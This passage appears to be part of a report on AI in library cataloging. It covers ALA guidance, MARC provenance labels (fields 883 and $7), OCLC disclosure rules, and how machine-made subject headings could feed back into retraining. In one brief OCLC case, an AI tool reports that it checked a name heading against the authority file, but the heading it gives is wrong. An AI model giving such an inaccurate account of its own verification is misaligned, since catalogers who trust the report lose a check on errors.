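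For its 2026 annual conference, ALA (2026) prepared guidance for all types of libraries. ALA's *Guidance on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Libraries* is more specific than the PCC's general principles:

| Question | What ALA calls for | What the library has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| What can AI do? | Draft descriptions, suggest terms and class numbers, and enrich metadata | Which of these it wants, if any |
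| Who decides? | Staff with relevant cataloging, language, cultural or subject expertise | Who has enough expertise |
| How do they review? | With full control to accept, edit or reject suggestions | How closely to check, and when to use samples |
| What about errors? | Staff document them and can reject or escalate AI output | How many errors are acceptable, and how to correct them |

The American Library Association (ALA) says that cataloging with AI must give people full control over suggestions, but it also allows sampling "where appropriate." These are hard to reconcile, because if staff check only a sample, nobody accepts or rejects the other suggestions. A library could argue that choosing the software and its threshold is a form of control, which is roughly how the German National Library works. Another could read the same guidance as ruling out automatic publication. ALA leaves the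 methods to local procedures, based on the scale and risk of the work.

Many libraries also find the expertise requirement hard to meet. ALA particularly wants qualified staff to have the final say on subject headings, local history, sensitive topics and works in languages other than English. But libraries often turn to AI for books in Arabic or Korean because nobody on staff can read them. A library that follows the guidance would have to find an outside reader, share the work with another library, or wait. This would protect readers from bad headings but keep some books in the backlog longer.

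### Work, skills and jobs

Another essay in *Theological Cataloging Bulletin*, *To Err Is Human, to Detect Errors Is Human-in-the-Loop*, objects to using catalogers as reviewers at all. It argues that AI will turn people into spell checkers for machines, a job word processors now do for people. Researchers often reassure catalogers that their expertise remains essential, but according to the essay, they usually mean essential for correcting a machine's work, and probably no cataloger wants to spend the day proofreading for a bot. The essay also argues that a library needs far fewer proofreaders than catalogers, and that AI's environmental impact makes the change even worse.

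Frenzel (2025), in *Smart enough to mislead*, goes further and argues that generative AI is fundamentally unsuited to cataloging because its output is unreliable, inconsistent and ethically problematic. The evidence on subject headings supports at least part of this, but it comes largely from older models and applies less to systems that check headings against approved lists and rules. The objection in *To Err Is Human* would still apply if the software improved, and if anything would become stronger, because the reviewer would have less to do.

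Supporters of assisted cataloging say that it will free people for more interesting work. The RDA Steering Committee (2025), which oversees a widely used set of cataloging rules, expects catalogers to concentrate on tasks that require critical thinking and difficult decisions. It also warns libraries not to assume that AI will save money through staff cuts. Freeing catalogers' time is a good reason to use software to transcribe titles or find duplicate records, and *Leave the Judgment to Me* would welcome help with both. It is a less convincing reason to use software for subject headings, since deciding what a book is about requires judgment. ALA says that automation moves most decisions to the end of a task, and singles out the choice of subject terms as work where this can do serious harm.

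The stronger argument for automation is that many works would otherwise have no subject terms. The German National Library added about 2.6 million digital publications in 2023, far more than catalogers could have described. Its software assigned a subject category to about 1.3 million digital publications that year, so readers can at least look for those by subject. But the library's history also supports the critics' concern about replacement, because its catalogers stopped assigning subjects to digital works two years before software began assigning categories to them. Poley and colleagues don't report how many cataloging jobs the library had before and after, so the effect on staffing is unclear. They do report that the service needs a permanent unit with skills in machine learning, software and data management as well as cataloging. Automation thus created some new jobs, though not necessarily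 ones the former catalogers could do.

The PCC's and ALA's positions on staffing are only advice, and a university or city that needs to reduce its library's budget can ignore them. ALA says libraries should use the time AI saves to improve services and working conditions, and should not use AI to justify cuts, deskilling or unpaid review work. It also recommends consulting staff and their unions before changing duties.

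Catalogers could lose skills even in libraries that keep all their staff. They learn a vocabulary by searching it, comparing related headings and seeing how others have used them. *Leave the Judgment to Me* argues that relying on suggestions would weaken this skill and make catalogers worse at judging the suggestions. OCLC Research reports similar concerns from its working group of metadata managers, who thought reviewing might be less engaging than cataloging and wondered how new catalogers would learn the basics. These concerns are reasonable, but no studies seem to have followed catalogers' skills over time. ALA advises libraries to preserve cataloging expertise and provide paid training, but doesn't say how much unassisted work that would take.

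The software also depends on catalogers' skills. Poley and colleagues write that people still need to create GND terms for new topics, produce the records used as the standard for training and testing, and catalog the subject areas where the software does badly. MEDLINE has already had this problem with new MeSH terms. Even a library that cares only about its software's performance therefore has a reason to keep some catalogers working without suggestions.

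## Labeling machine-made metadata in shared catalogs

If a cataloger accepts a program's suggestion of *Medical ethics* for Skloot's *The Immortal Life of Henrietta Lacks*, libraries that copy the record see only the heading. Without a label, they can't tell whether a person chose it, software added it without review, or a person accepted the software's suggestion after a glance.

Labels are most useful when an error looks plausible. OCLC Research describes a case in which an AI tool received an archive's finding aid and instructions to provide name headings verified against the Library of Congress's authority file. The tool produced *Bukowski, Charles, 1920-1994* and reported that it had checked the heading, but the approved form is *Bukowski, Charles*. A label showing that the heading came from AI would have given a cataloger a reason to look it up.

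Labels also make it easier to correct errors in bulk. If a library discovers that one version of a program assigns *Genetics* too often, it can recheck the headings from that version instead of the whole catalog. This requires labeling individual headings, because the same record may also contain headings that people chose.

### The parts of field 883

MARC field 883 can label a single heading in this way. Below are two headings from the record for Skloot's book, with an invented label for the second:

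```
650 #0 $a HeLa cells
650 #0 $8 1\p $a Medical ethics
883 0# $8 1\p $a headingfinder-v2 $c 0.85 $d 20261102 $x 20271231 $q XXX
```

The # signs are blanks, and XXX takes the place of a library's code.

| Part of field 883 | In the sample | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| First indicator | `0` | Software produced the heading without human help. A 1 means partly machine-generated, a 2 means not machine-generated, and a blank gives no information |
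| `$8` | `1\p` | Links the label to the heading with the same code. The *p* stands for provenance |
| `$a` | `headingfinder-v2` | The process that produced the heading |
| `$c` | `0.85` | Confidence, from 0 to 1 |
| `$d` | `20261102` | The date of the heading, November 2, 2026 |
| `$x` | `20271231` | The date when the heading is expected to stop being valid |
| `$q` | `XXX` | The agency that used the process |

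*HeLa cells* has no `$8`, so the label doesn't apply to it.

The sample follows the field's official specification, the Library of Congress' *883* (2020). One of its examples links an 883 field to a heading for antique bottles, which OCLC's software had added with a confidence of 0.85. The same 883 field also labels a subject code elsewhere in the record. But each 883 field can hold only one confidence value, so a program that gave seven headings different scores would need seven 883 fields.

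Other subfields can hold a link to a description of the process (`$u`) or the number of the record that supplied the data (`$w`). The `$w` subfield would suit tools that reuse headings from similar books, since a cataloger could open the source record and judge whether the books were alike.

Like other confidence scores, these values aren't directly comparable across sources. In the specification's examples, OCLC gives 0.5 to a Dewey class number from a fully automatic program, while the Library of Congress gives 1 to a number from AutoDewey, which combines machine assistance with human review.

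The expiry date was designed for data that the agency expects to replace. In one example, an invented program at the National Library of Norway assigns a Dewey number that expires when a new edition of the German Dewey classification is due. A library could likewise set an expiry date on subject headings to remind staff to re-index a book with a newer model.

Nobody appears to have published a count of the libraries that use field 883. According to OCLC's *883 Metadata Provenance*, every subfield is optional and WorldCat doesn't index the field. A cataloger therefore can't search WorldCat's indexes for all the headings with a particular label.

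### How the field developed

The German National Library, the Library of Congress and OCLC proposed the provenance field in *Data Provenance in the MARC 21 Bibliographic Format* (Library of Congress, 2012). Their immediate concern was class numbers that software had generated or copied. They considered either adding a few subfields to the existing classification fields or creating a separate field that could link to any part of a record. The committee that reviews changes to MARC chose the separate field in June 2012, so libraries can now use it for subject headings too.

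The proposal treated headings chosen by a person as the default, which needed no label. This spared libraries from changing millions of old records, but a missing label could mean either that a person chose the heading or that nobody recorded where it came from.

In January 2020, the German National Library proposed a value for human-made metadata. The MARC Advisory Committee approved it unanimously, according to its *MAC Meeting Minutes* (2020), and the field's name changed from "Machine-generated Metadata Provenance" to "Metadata Provenance." The committee's secretary, Everett Allgood, pointed out that people and software keep changing records, so the line between human and machine work can move. Allgood raised the possibility of using the word "curated," but another member advised against it. The field still has no code showing that a person has checked a machine-made heading.

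OCLC's documentation doesn't fully reflect the change. For holdings records, which describe a library's own copies, OCLC's *883 Machine-Generated Metadata Provenance* still uses the field's old name and omits the value for human-made data.

### Putting the label inside the heading

A working group on MARC and the RDA cataloging rules examined provenance more broadly in the Library of Congress' *Recording Data Provenance in the MARC 21 Formats* (2020), which the committee discussed in January 2021. The paper identified a serious weakness in field 883, which depends on `$8` to connect a label with a heading. Many library systems aren't set up to use `$8`, so they might store the label and the heading without showing that they belong together.

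The working group considered several remedies, including a set of parallel formats just for provenance. The committee didn't want to pursue new formats, and in January 2022 it approved a simpler solution. A heading can now carry its own label, usually in subfield `$7`. The Library of Congress' *Appendix J* (2025) includes a heading for Aristotle from the GND, shortened here:

```
600 07 $a Aristoteles $d v384-v322 $2 gnd $7 (dpermw)aep-gnd
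```

The code in parentheses gives the type of provenance information, and *aep-gnd* is its value, which apparently names an automatic procedure at the German National Library, since an example in the 2020 paper labels the library's similarly named *aep-lc* as fully machine-generated.

Software that copies the whole heading will copy this label too, so the label should be less likely to be lost than a separate field. But it contains less information than field 883, which has a place for both a process and a confidence value. The codes for `$7` follow RDA, and the working group noted that RDA had no equivalent for either.

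The National Library of Medicine didn't think supporters of the change had made a sufficient case, according to the MARC Advisory Committee's *MAC Meeting Minutes* (2022). Some fields already used `$7` for other purposes, with about four million instances in WorldCat's web-link field alone, so the committee had to choose other subfields for provenance in those fields. Thurstan Young of the British Library recommended that templates or small programs fill in the labels, because catalogers would likely make mistakes typing the codes by hand.

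Later changes have had little to do with AI. The Library of Congress' *Tagging Transliteration Schemes and BCP 47 in Data Provenance Subfields* (2025) reports that in 2025 the committee approved codes for recording transliteration schemes. None of the 2025 or 2026 titles in the Library of Congress' *MARC Proposals* mentions AI-generated metadata, and neither does the MARC Advisory Committee's draft agenda for July 2026, *MAC Annual 2026 Agenda* (2026). Libraries therefore have to label LLM output with fields designed for older software.

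### Labels in BIBFRAME

BIBFRAME, the linked-data format the Library of Congress is moving to, records provenance in AdminMetadata. FOLIO (2024), an open-source library system, describes how it would use AdminMetadata when converting a MARC record. The software version goes into an element called `generationProcess`, and other elements hold the responsible agent, the date and the record's status.

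This resembles field 883, but in FOLIO's description the information applies to a whole resource. It would show that a program had converted the record for Skloot's book, but not that a different program had chosen *Medical ethics*. MARC makes the same distinction. According to the Library of Congress, field 884 is for records that a machine has converted from another format. Converting a heading doesn't mean a machine chose it, because a person may have done so decades earlier.

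### Labeling works that were made with AI

A book written with AI needs a different kind of label from a heading assigned by AI. If a publisher uses ChatGPT to write a travel guide and a cataloger describes the guide without AI, the record should mention ChatGPT's part in the book but not label the headings as machine-made. Skloot's book was written without AI, so if a machine assigns it a heading, the record should label only that heading.

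The Program for Cooperative Cataloging (PCC) has separate guidance for works made with AI. Its FAQ dates from November 2023, according to UW-Milwaukee's *Ethical AI and Librarianship*, and the PCC updated it in May 2026. According to Oliver and Echols's January 2026 summary, catalogers should treat the AI program as a related work rather than an author, name the people or organizations that used the program or edited its output, and add relevant notes and subject or genre terms. At that time, the guidance covered only the original version of RDA, although PCC members are gradually moving to a newer one.

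*Member Comment Requested for the Proposed AI/ Computer-Generated Material Policy*, from the Illinois library consortium SHARE, would have catalogers enter the AI program's name in MARC field 730 for AI-assisted translations and works made wholly or partly by AI. A separate section covers works that don't name a program or disclose the use of AI.

### What OCLC asks libraries to disclose

OCLC tells libraries that it will not prevent them from adding AI-generated metadata to WorldCat. A ban would be hard to enforce anyway, because *Medical ethics* looks the same whether a person or a program chose it. OCLC relies on libraries to disclose what they have done. OCLC's *Special Cataloging Guidelines* distinguish three situations:

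- **AI generated the whole record, and no cataloger has reviewed it against the work.** The library gives the record encoding level 5, which marks it as preliminary, and adds a note in field 588 with the date.
- **AI added to an existing record, and no cataloger has reviewed the result against the work.** The library adds a note, which can name the part that AI wrote, such as the table of contents. It may also lower the record to level 5 if the AI's headings don't match the authority file and nobody has checked them.
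- **A cataloger has reviewed the record with the work in hand.** If this happens before the record enters WorldCat, the library leaves out the note. If it happens later, the cataloger may delete the note and raise the encoding level.

OCLC's note is therefore a warning that nobody has reviewed the output rather than a permanent record of where the metadata came from. If Aycock had checked CatalogerGPT's conference records against the e-books before adding them to WorldCat, the rule would not have called for any mention of the chatbot.

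There is a reasonable argument for this. Catalogers don't normally label headings they have copied from another library and checked, and a permanent AI note might make readers distrust a good record. But review doesn't catch every error. If a library later learned that a program had a systematic fault, it couldn't use these notes to find the program's reviewed headings. The note also doesn't have to name the program, even for unreviewed headings.

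### Local practice at two universities

Harvard takes a stricter approach to unreviewed records. Under its *Alma AI metadata assistant DRAFT*, a guide to the AI assistant in its library system, every record the assistant creates gets encoding level 5 and a local code. The code keeps the record out of WorldCat, so a mistake in an unreviewed record should stay at Harvard. A cataloger is supposed to verify every element that AI added, remove the 588 note and then remove the code.

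Harvard's own readers have less protection, because these records appear in its public catalog unless staff suppress them. Staff can recognize unreviewed AI metadata by the 588 note or by a `$7` label in the summary field. The draft lets a cataloger keep the summary's label after review but recommends deleting the note. The record may then still show that the summary came from AI, but no longer show that the headings did. Alma's record versions and reports can also help staff identify AI-assisted records, but another library that copies the record may not have access to them.

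American University Library, which uses JSTOR Seeklight, labels AI-generated metadata for readers. Its policy (American University Library, 2025) requires every record with such metadata to include an AI-Generated Metadata Control field and an AI-Generated Metadata Statement field. The policy also calls for people to review every title, description and subject, and to check other fields selectively, using confidence scores and samples.

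This label shows where metadata came from, and the policy has no exception for reviewed records. However, AI can contribute to 13 kinds of information under the policy, from the title to the publisher's name, and a general label doesn't show whether AI suggested the date or only the description. Readers who find a mistake can at least report it to the address given in the policy.

### Labeling a suggestion that a cataloger accepted

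The labels above work best when a person or a program did all the work, but often both did some of it. Metadata managers in the OCLC working group asked when AI-generated content becomes simply "cataloger-reviewed content," as copied cataloging does after a cataloger checks it.

AutoDewey offers a useful precedent. A program proposes a Dewey number and a person reviews it, and the Library of Congress's example codes the result as partly machine-generated. By the same logic, a subject heading that a cataloger accepts from a list should have a 1 in field 883, even if the cataloger changes nothing. The table applies this precedent and OCLC's rule to five cases:

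| How the heading got into the record | First indicator of field 883 | OCLC's note in field 588 |
|---|---|---|
| Software added it without review | 0 | Yes |
| Cataloger accepted it without looking at the book | 1 | Yes |
| Cataloger accepted it after checking the book | 1 | No |
| Cataloger checked the book and added a place to the suggested heading | 1 | No |
| Cataloger rejected the suggestions and chose another heading | 2, or no label | No |

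Neither label is sufficient by itself. Field 883 has the same code whether a cataloger reviewed a suggestion carefully or accepted it with a careless click. OCLC's note separates those two cases, but when the note is absent, the heading could be either a reviewed suggestion or one that a cataloger chose unaided. To record both the heading's origin and the review, a library could describe the review in field 883's free-text `$a`, for example "headingfinder-v2, checked against book."

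The last row is also less clear than it seems, since a cataloger who rejects *Genetics* and chooses *Medical genetics* may still have been influenced by the suggestion. No label can reliably record that influence, because the cataloger may not be aware of it.

Suggestions based on existing records are also difficult to label, because a person may have created a heading for another book while software decided that it might fit this one. According to OCLC's *WorldShare Record Manager release notes September 2025* (2025), its tool links each suggested heading to the WorldCat record it came from. In the specification's example of a Dewey number copied from a parallel record, the label is "fully machine-generated" even though the German National Library had assigned the number. The code therefore describes how the data got into this record, and `$w` can identify the record it came from.

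### How a heading loses its label

The labeled heading *Medical ethics* could lose its label at several points on its way from one library to another:

1. **Saving.** In Alma, AI additions to an existing record appear in purple, or in orange if there is a warning. According to Harvard, the colors disappear when the cataloger saves the record. Unless the software or the cataloger has also added a label to the record, the next person to open it sees an ordinary heading.
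2. **Sending to WorldCat.** Field 883 isn't among the fields that OCLC lists as discarded from WorldCat records, so it should survive this step. But a library can remove it before sending the record, and nothing in OCLC's guidelines on AI-generated metadata asks for it.
3. **Reviewing.** A cataloger at another library checks the record against the book and deletes the 588 note. Libraries that copied the record earlier still have the note, while those that copy it afterward don't.
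4. **Copying.** The receiving system may not support `$8`. If it drops the link but keeps field 883, the record shows that software did something, but not which heading it added.
5. **Editing.** A cataloger changes *Medical ethics* to *Medical ethics--United States* and leaves the label alone. The label still has the old date and confidence value, although a person has now changed the heading.
6. **Displaying or extracting.** The library's public catalog may show the heading without field 883. Someone who builds a dataset from the subject fields alone will also leave the label behind, which makes it harder to filter machine-made headings out of training data.
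7. **Converting to BIBFRAME.** In 2024, the conversion programs didn't yet include `$7`, according to the Library of Congress' *Adding Subfield $7 for Data Provenance to Additional Fields* (2024). The conversion rules of the Library of Congress also usually skip elements that its own records seldom contain. A rarely used label could therefore disappear even if the heading converts perfectly.

Some of these losses would be fairly easy to prevent. A program could add the label when a cataloger accepts a suggestion, and change the first indicator from 0 to 1 when somebody edits a machine-made heading. A library could test its import and export settings with a few labeled records. Restoring a lost label is much harder, because the heading contains no evidence of who or what chose it.

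If some libraries label their machine-made headings and others don't, a cataloger can't assume that an unlabeled heading is human-made. The specific value for human-made metadata helps only if libraries use it consistently, which would mean labeling the ordinary work that the 2012 proposal deliberately left unlabeled.

### Merging duplicate records

WorldCat often contains several records for the same edition of a book, because libraries have created them separately. OCLC merges these duplicates, partly with AI. In August 2023, it launched a machine learning model that identifies them. More than 300 catalogers helped by giving feedback on 34,000 records. By February 2025, this work had removed 5.4 million duplicates, and OCLC was extending the process to all formats, languages and scripts, according to the ISSN International Centre's *Implementing AI to further scale and accelerate WorldCat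 de-duplication* (2025). OCLC Research later put the total at more than 9 million.

Merging records lets readers see fewer repeated results and catalogers concentrate their corrections on one record. But a wrong merge may combine two editions of a book, or two different books with similar titles, and the effects can reach every library that uses the shared record. Neither account gives an error rate, but for illustration, if only one merge in a thousand were wrong, 9 million removals would include about 9,000 mistakes.

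OCLC Research describes two safeguards, cautious decision rules and human oversight of complex cases, and says that OCLC continues to test and refine the model. These are sensible precautions, but other libraries can't judge how well they work without error rates for different languages and formats.

Merging can also confuse provenance labels. Suppose one record for Skloot's book has the machine-made heading *Medical ethics*, and a duplicate has a class number that a person chose. Both records use the link code `1\p`, which only has to be unique within a record. If the merging software combined all the fields without renumbering the links, each label would appear to apply to both the heading and the class number. Similarly, a 588 note saying "Record generated by AI" would be wrong for a merged record that had gained several human-made headings, but deleting the note would hide the origin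 of the rest.

Neither account explains how OCLC undoes a wrong merge. In principle, OCLC would need a saved copy of the deleted record and a list of the libraries that had been using it. Staff would also have to decide which of the two restored records should keep any corrections made since the merge. Libraries that had copied the merged record would need to replace it themselves or receive an update. Field 883 could make the separation easier if the merging software used `$w` to note which record each heading came from.

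## How machine-made metadata enters later models

A machine-made heading can keep influencing software long after it has lost the label that identifies it as machine-made. If a library retrains its indexing program on recent records, some of them may contain the program's own output. A retrieval tool can copy a machine-made heading onto similar books without any training. Developers of general LLMs can also use machine-made metadata to choose, sort or describe the books and papers in their training data. Retraining and retrieval can repeat old errors in new subject terms, while in LLM training a wrong subject term mostly affects which texts the model learns from.

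### Retraining on records that software helped make

MTIX, MEDLINE's current indexing program, was trained on records from 2007 to 2022. Its predecessor, MTIA, was already indexing 40 percent of MEDLINE's journals in 2021, so MTIX could easily have learned to repeat MTIA's errors. When a librarian asked about this at a public session in February 2024, staff replied that they had taken care to use only records that people had indexed, with no input from MTIA (National Library of Medicine, 2024).

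That answer doesn't rule out all influence from software, because throughout those years indexers could consult suggestions from an older program, the Medical Text Indexer (MTI). *12 years on* (Mork, Aronson and Demner-Fushman, 2017) reports that in the year to November 2014, MTI did the first round of indexing for 27,068 of 673,125 articles, or 4 percent. The library hasn't said whether MTIX's training set includes such records. "Human-indexed" therefore means that a person chose the final terms, possibly after seeing MTI's suggestions. The influence was probably modest, because MTI's terms often differed from the indexers' and some experienced indexers rarely looked at them.

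MTI itself learned from recent records. It chose 12 of the check tags, such as *Female* and *Aged*, with a model trained on the previous three years of indexing. It also used counts of how often each journal's articles received each term, as described in *The road from manual to automatic semantic indexing of biomedical literature* (Krithara and colleagues, 2023). Over five years, 89 percent of the articles in the journal *Cryobiology* had the term *Cryopreservation*, so MTI could suggest it even for an article whose title and abstract contained no indication of it. The library updated these counts every year, and using them raised precision by 4.4 percentage points.

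The rule was sensible while people did the indexing, but under full automation the program would be counting its own decisions. If *Cryobiology* began publishing on other subjects, the software might keep assigning *Cryopreservation*, and the next year's count would appear to confirm that the term was still common. Krithara and colleagues don't say whether the library left automatically indexed articles out of the counts. Any such error had little time to build up, because MTIX replaced MTIA two years after full automation.

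MTIX has the opposite problem. Its training data is largely free of machine indexing but gets older every year, and contains no examples of MeSH terms introduced after the data was collected. Krithara and colleagues describe a plan to have curators index a small set of articles by hand for each new term, and for each old term whose meaning has changed. Each set would include articles that look as if they need the term but don't. In February 2024, the National Library of Medicine was also planning to experiment with training data made with the help of other AI. This would be cheaper, but MTIX would learn to apply a new term the way another model applies it.

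OCLC's cataloging tools appear to be designed to learn from how catalogers respond to their suggestions. Catalogers' decisions to accept or ignore a suggested heading "help improve future recommendations," according to Information Today, which doesn't explain how. These decisions are useful evidence but hard to interpret. A cataloger who accepts *Medical ethics* after reading the book sends the same signal as one who accepts it at a glance. Ignoring a heading could mean that it was wrong, that the record already had a similar one, or that the cataloger never read the list. And if OCLC uses only these decisions, the tool can't learn about headings it failed to suggest.

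### Artificial records for rare terms

Machine-made training data can also help. For the LLMs4Subjects competition, Suominen and colleagues had too few records for the size of the GND subject vocabulary, so they had an LLM write more. They gave it a real record with its subject terms, plus one random GND term, and asked for a new record that fit all the terms. The random term kept the LLM from merely rephrasing the original and gave rare terms some examples. They generated three artificial records for each real one.

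With 81,937 real records and 200,035 terms in the full vocabulary, an even draw would have given about 71 percent of the terms at least one artificial example in each language. But Omikuji gained only about 0.03 on a ranking score that runs from 0 to 1 and rewards correct terms near the top of the list, and most of that gain came from the first batch. Artificial records didn't improve XTransformer, so the team trained it only on real ones.

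This differs from retraining a program on its own indexing because the LLM wrote the text, while most of the subject terms came from the library's specialists. Omikuji therefore couldn't learn an LLM's tendency to omit certain terms. The main risk is that the invented titles and abstracts don't resemble those of real books.

### Copying from similar records

A retrieval tool can suggest a heading for new records as soon as the heading is in the catalog, without being retrained. Suppose a cataloger accepts *HeLa cells* for a biography of another cancer patient because the tool found it on the record for Skloot's book. If the tool's index includes the new record, a search for the next such biography can find two records with the heading instead of one. Staff can correct this just as quickly, because the tool stops suggesting the heading once they remove it from both records and update the index.

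Copying also tends to exaggerate whatever is already common. A program might assign a heading when at least three of the five most similar records have it. If 40 percent of the records on a topic have the heading, and the five are a random selection of them, the program will assign it to 32 percent of new works. If it then searches only those new records, the share falls to 19 percent in the next round and then to 5 percent. A heading that starts at 60 percent rises to 68, 81 and 95 percent. In a real catalog, the older records and catalogers who review the suggestions would slow this down.

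KI-FSPrompt also relies on similar records, but Kähler and colleagues tested it with a collection that subject experts had indexed by hand. Its good results therefore don't show how well it would work if software had indexed many of those records.

### Books and papers for general LLMs

Harvard's Institutional Books dataset shows how catalog metadata reaches LLM developers. *Institutional Books 1.0* (Cargnelutti et al., 2025) describes 983,004 public-domain volumes from Harvard Library, with about 242 billion tokens of text, released for AI training and research. Each volume has metadata with field names that show its origin. Fields ending in `_src` hold data from the source, such as Harvard's catalog records. Fields ending in `_gen` hold data the project generated with software, including the detected language, a score for the quality of the scanned text, likely duplicates, and a broad Library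 of Congress Classification topic that a classifier assigned from the existing metadata.

A developer who wants only the catalog's own subjects can ignore the machine-made topic. This is much simpler than finding labels in MARC records. But `_src` shows only that a value came from the source, which doesn't guarantee that a person chose it. This matters little for this dataset because libraries cataloged most of these old books long before LLMs existed, but it would matter for a collection of recent books.

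Errors in these fields can affect which books an LLM learns from, but they don't change the text of the books. If software labels a Yiddish book as Hebrew, a developer collecting Yiddish texts will miss it, and the LLM will have a little less Yiddish to learn from. If the developer uses topics to balance the training data, books in the wrong category will distort the balance. An LLM can learn a wrong heading directly only if the developer includes the metadata in the training text or the training data contains catalog pages from the web.

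OpenAlex, a free database of research publications, does much the same for papers. Its roughly 4,500 topics are almost entirely machine-made. Software grouped papers by their citations, an LLM named the groups, and a classifier now assigns topics to papers using information such as the title, abstract, journal and citations. Anyone can download the results, and researchers use them to compare fields and find papers. But LLM developers seldom publish enough detail about their training data to show whether a particular model learned from papers chosen by topic.

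OpenAlex also includes MeSH terms for papers that have them. Its format records the term, any subheading and whether the topic is a major one, but not whether a person or MTIX did the indexing. MEDLINE does record this, so a developer who wants only human indexing would have to match the papers to their MEDLINE records.

### How a rare term could fade

A simple model shows why retraining on recent records could be a problem. Let *h* be the share of relevant works to which people give a certain rare term, and *m* the share of new records that software makes. Let *p* be the share of relevant works that have the term in the latest batch of records, whoever made them. The library trains its program on that batch, and the program then assigns the term at a fraction *r* of the rate it saw in training. In the next batch, the share is

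$$p_{\text{next}} = (1 - m)h + m\,r\,p$$

The first part comes from people and the second from software. After enough rounds, *p* stops changing. Setting the new share equal to the old one gives the long-run value:

$$p^{*} = \frac{(1 - m)h}{1 - m\,r}$$

Suppose people assign the subject heading *Racism in medicine* to 80 percent of the books that should have it (*h* = 0.8), and software assigns it 70 percent as often as it appears in the training data (*r* = 0.7). The table compares retraining on the latest batch with training only on human-made records.

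| Share of new records made by software | Long-run share with the term, retraining on the latest batch | Share with the term, training only on human-made records |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| 0.9 | 0.22 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.56 |

The two policies give similar results when software makes half of the records, but very different results when it makes 90 percent. The program's first batch lowers the share to 0.58 under either policy. If the library keeps retraining on the latest batch, the next two rounds lower the share to 0.45 and then 0.36 because each round starts from a lower rate, even though the program is no worse at learning than before.

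In the model, *h*, *m* and *r* stay the same, the library discards all earlier batches, nobody corrects the software's records, and people choose headings independently of the software's suggestions. If catalogers stay close to those suggestions, *h* will fall too. In practice, *r* would probably fall as well, because classifiers perform worse on terms with fewer examples.

The value of 0.7 is an illustration, but it isn't extreme. Dividing a program's recall by its precision gives the number of terms it assigns relative to the human indexers. In the National Library of Medicine's tests, this ratio was about 0.66 for MTIA and 0.95 for MTIX. Even at 0.95, the long-run share would be 0.55 if software made 90 percent of the records and the library retrained on the latest batch. The ratios are averages over all terms, so *r* could be much lower for a rare one. None of these figures is a forecast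 for MEDLINE, because the library didn't train MTIX on automatically indexed records.

If *r* is above 1, a term spreads too widely. Let *h* and *p* now be shares of all works instead of just the relevant ones. Suppose people give *Gender identity* to 1 percent of works, software makes 90 percent of new records, and *r* is 1.1. The long-run share is then 10 percent, so most of the works with the term shouldn't have it. The share would rise slowly, reaching only 1.9 percent after ten rounds. But if *r* were 1.2, *m* times *r* would be greater than 1, and the term would keep spreading until it was on nearly every record or someone intervened.

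### Model collapse and the replies to it

Researchers have studied a similar problem in models that generate text and images. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a small language model, OPT-125m, on Wikipedia articles. They had it generate a new dataset, fine-tuned the next model on that, and repeated the process. The models got worse at predicting real text and started producing strange passages. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colors. When the researchers kept 10 percent of the original data in each round, the decline was much smaller.

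Rare terms disappear first, and chance alone can remove them. If a term belongs on one record in a thousand and a program generates a training set of 1,000 records, there is a 37 percent chance that none will have it. If none does, a classifier trained only on that set cannot suggest the term.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that developers don't usually throw away their old data. They trained models for text, images and molecules over repeated rounds, either replacing the old data with new data each time or adding the new data to the old. Replacement made the models steadily worse, while accumulation largely prevented this. In the simple case of linear regression, the error grew in proportion to the number of rounds under replacement, but under accumulation it never exceeded π²/6 (about 1.64) times the error of the first round.

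In the feedback model for subject terms, keeping old records does not stop the decline. The random noise added in each round of the regression case partly cancels out as data accumulates, but consistent omissions of a term do not. Suppose the library in the example keeps all its records and retrains on the whole collection, with software making 90 percent of the new ones. The share of relevant works with the term in the training data falls from 0.80 to about 0.67 when the collection has doubled, and to about 0.47 when it is ten times its original size. The share still falls toward 0.22, but much more slowly.

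A large, old database benefits greatly from that delay. According to Wilson, MEDLINE had over 32 million records in 2024 and added about 912,000 that year. At that rate, it would take about 35 years to double. New terms and new collections don't have such a large stock of human-made examples.

Later work also suggests that the kind of error matters. Dohmatob and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Model Collapse*, found that when synthetic data differs systematically from real data, even a small fraction of it can keep a model from improving as its training set grows. Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, counted eight definitions of model collapse and argued that the most alarming predictions rest on unrealistic assumptions about how developers train models. These papers conflict less than their titles suggest, because retraining can do lasting damage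 without making a model useless.

In *Beyond Model Collapse* (2025), Feng and colleagues found that selecting the better synthetic examples can prevent the decline, even if the selection is imperfect. This is encouraging for libraries whose catalogers review suggested terms. But if catalogers only reject bad terms and don't add missing ones, their review will improve precision without stopping rare terms from fading.

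Catalogs also differ from these experiments in ways that protect them. A subject indexing program doesn't write the books it indexes, so the quality of its input doesn't decline. A program that can choose only approved terms won't start producing nonsense. And a term that disappears from new records is still in the authority file, where a cataloger or a lexical matcher can find it. The loss of rare terms is the part of model collapse most likely to affect libraries.

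### What libraries have measured

No one appears to have published a direct measurement of this kind of feedback in library data. Giustini and colleagues call for research on how the effects of automated indexing build up over time. They also say that machine learning has helped amplify existing biases in MEDLINE's indexing, but the pilot study they cite for this covered only 20 articles and didn't compare successive versions of the software.

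The use of some terms has changed since automation. In 2024, a user told the National Library of Medicine that *Sensitivity and Specificity* and *United Kingdom* had become much less common. The user also suggested that people may have assigned these terms too often in the past, in which case the drop would be an improvement. The library was aware of such changes but hadn't formally analyzed them. It expected MTIX to use terms in proportions closer to those of recent human indexing.

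*National Institutes of Health funding to neurosurgery departments, FY2015–FY2025* (2026) provides some indirect evidence. As a small part of their study, Lawson McLean, Kahr and Senft searched PubMed for neurosurgery papers both by MeSH term alone and with additional keywords. The MeSH search found 66 percent as many records as the broader one for papers from 2015, and 45 percent as many for papers from 2023.

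That is a large drop, but it began before full automation, and the period ended before MTIX came into use. PubMed also includes many papers from outside MEDLINE, which have no MeSH terms. If their share grew, the MeSH search would have found a smaller proportion of papers even with perfect indexing. The broader search may also have returned some irrelevant papers. The result is a good reason not to measure a field's output by MeSH terms alone, but it doesn't show whether software has been trained on its own errors.

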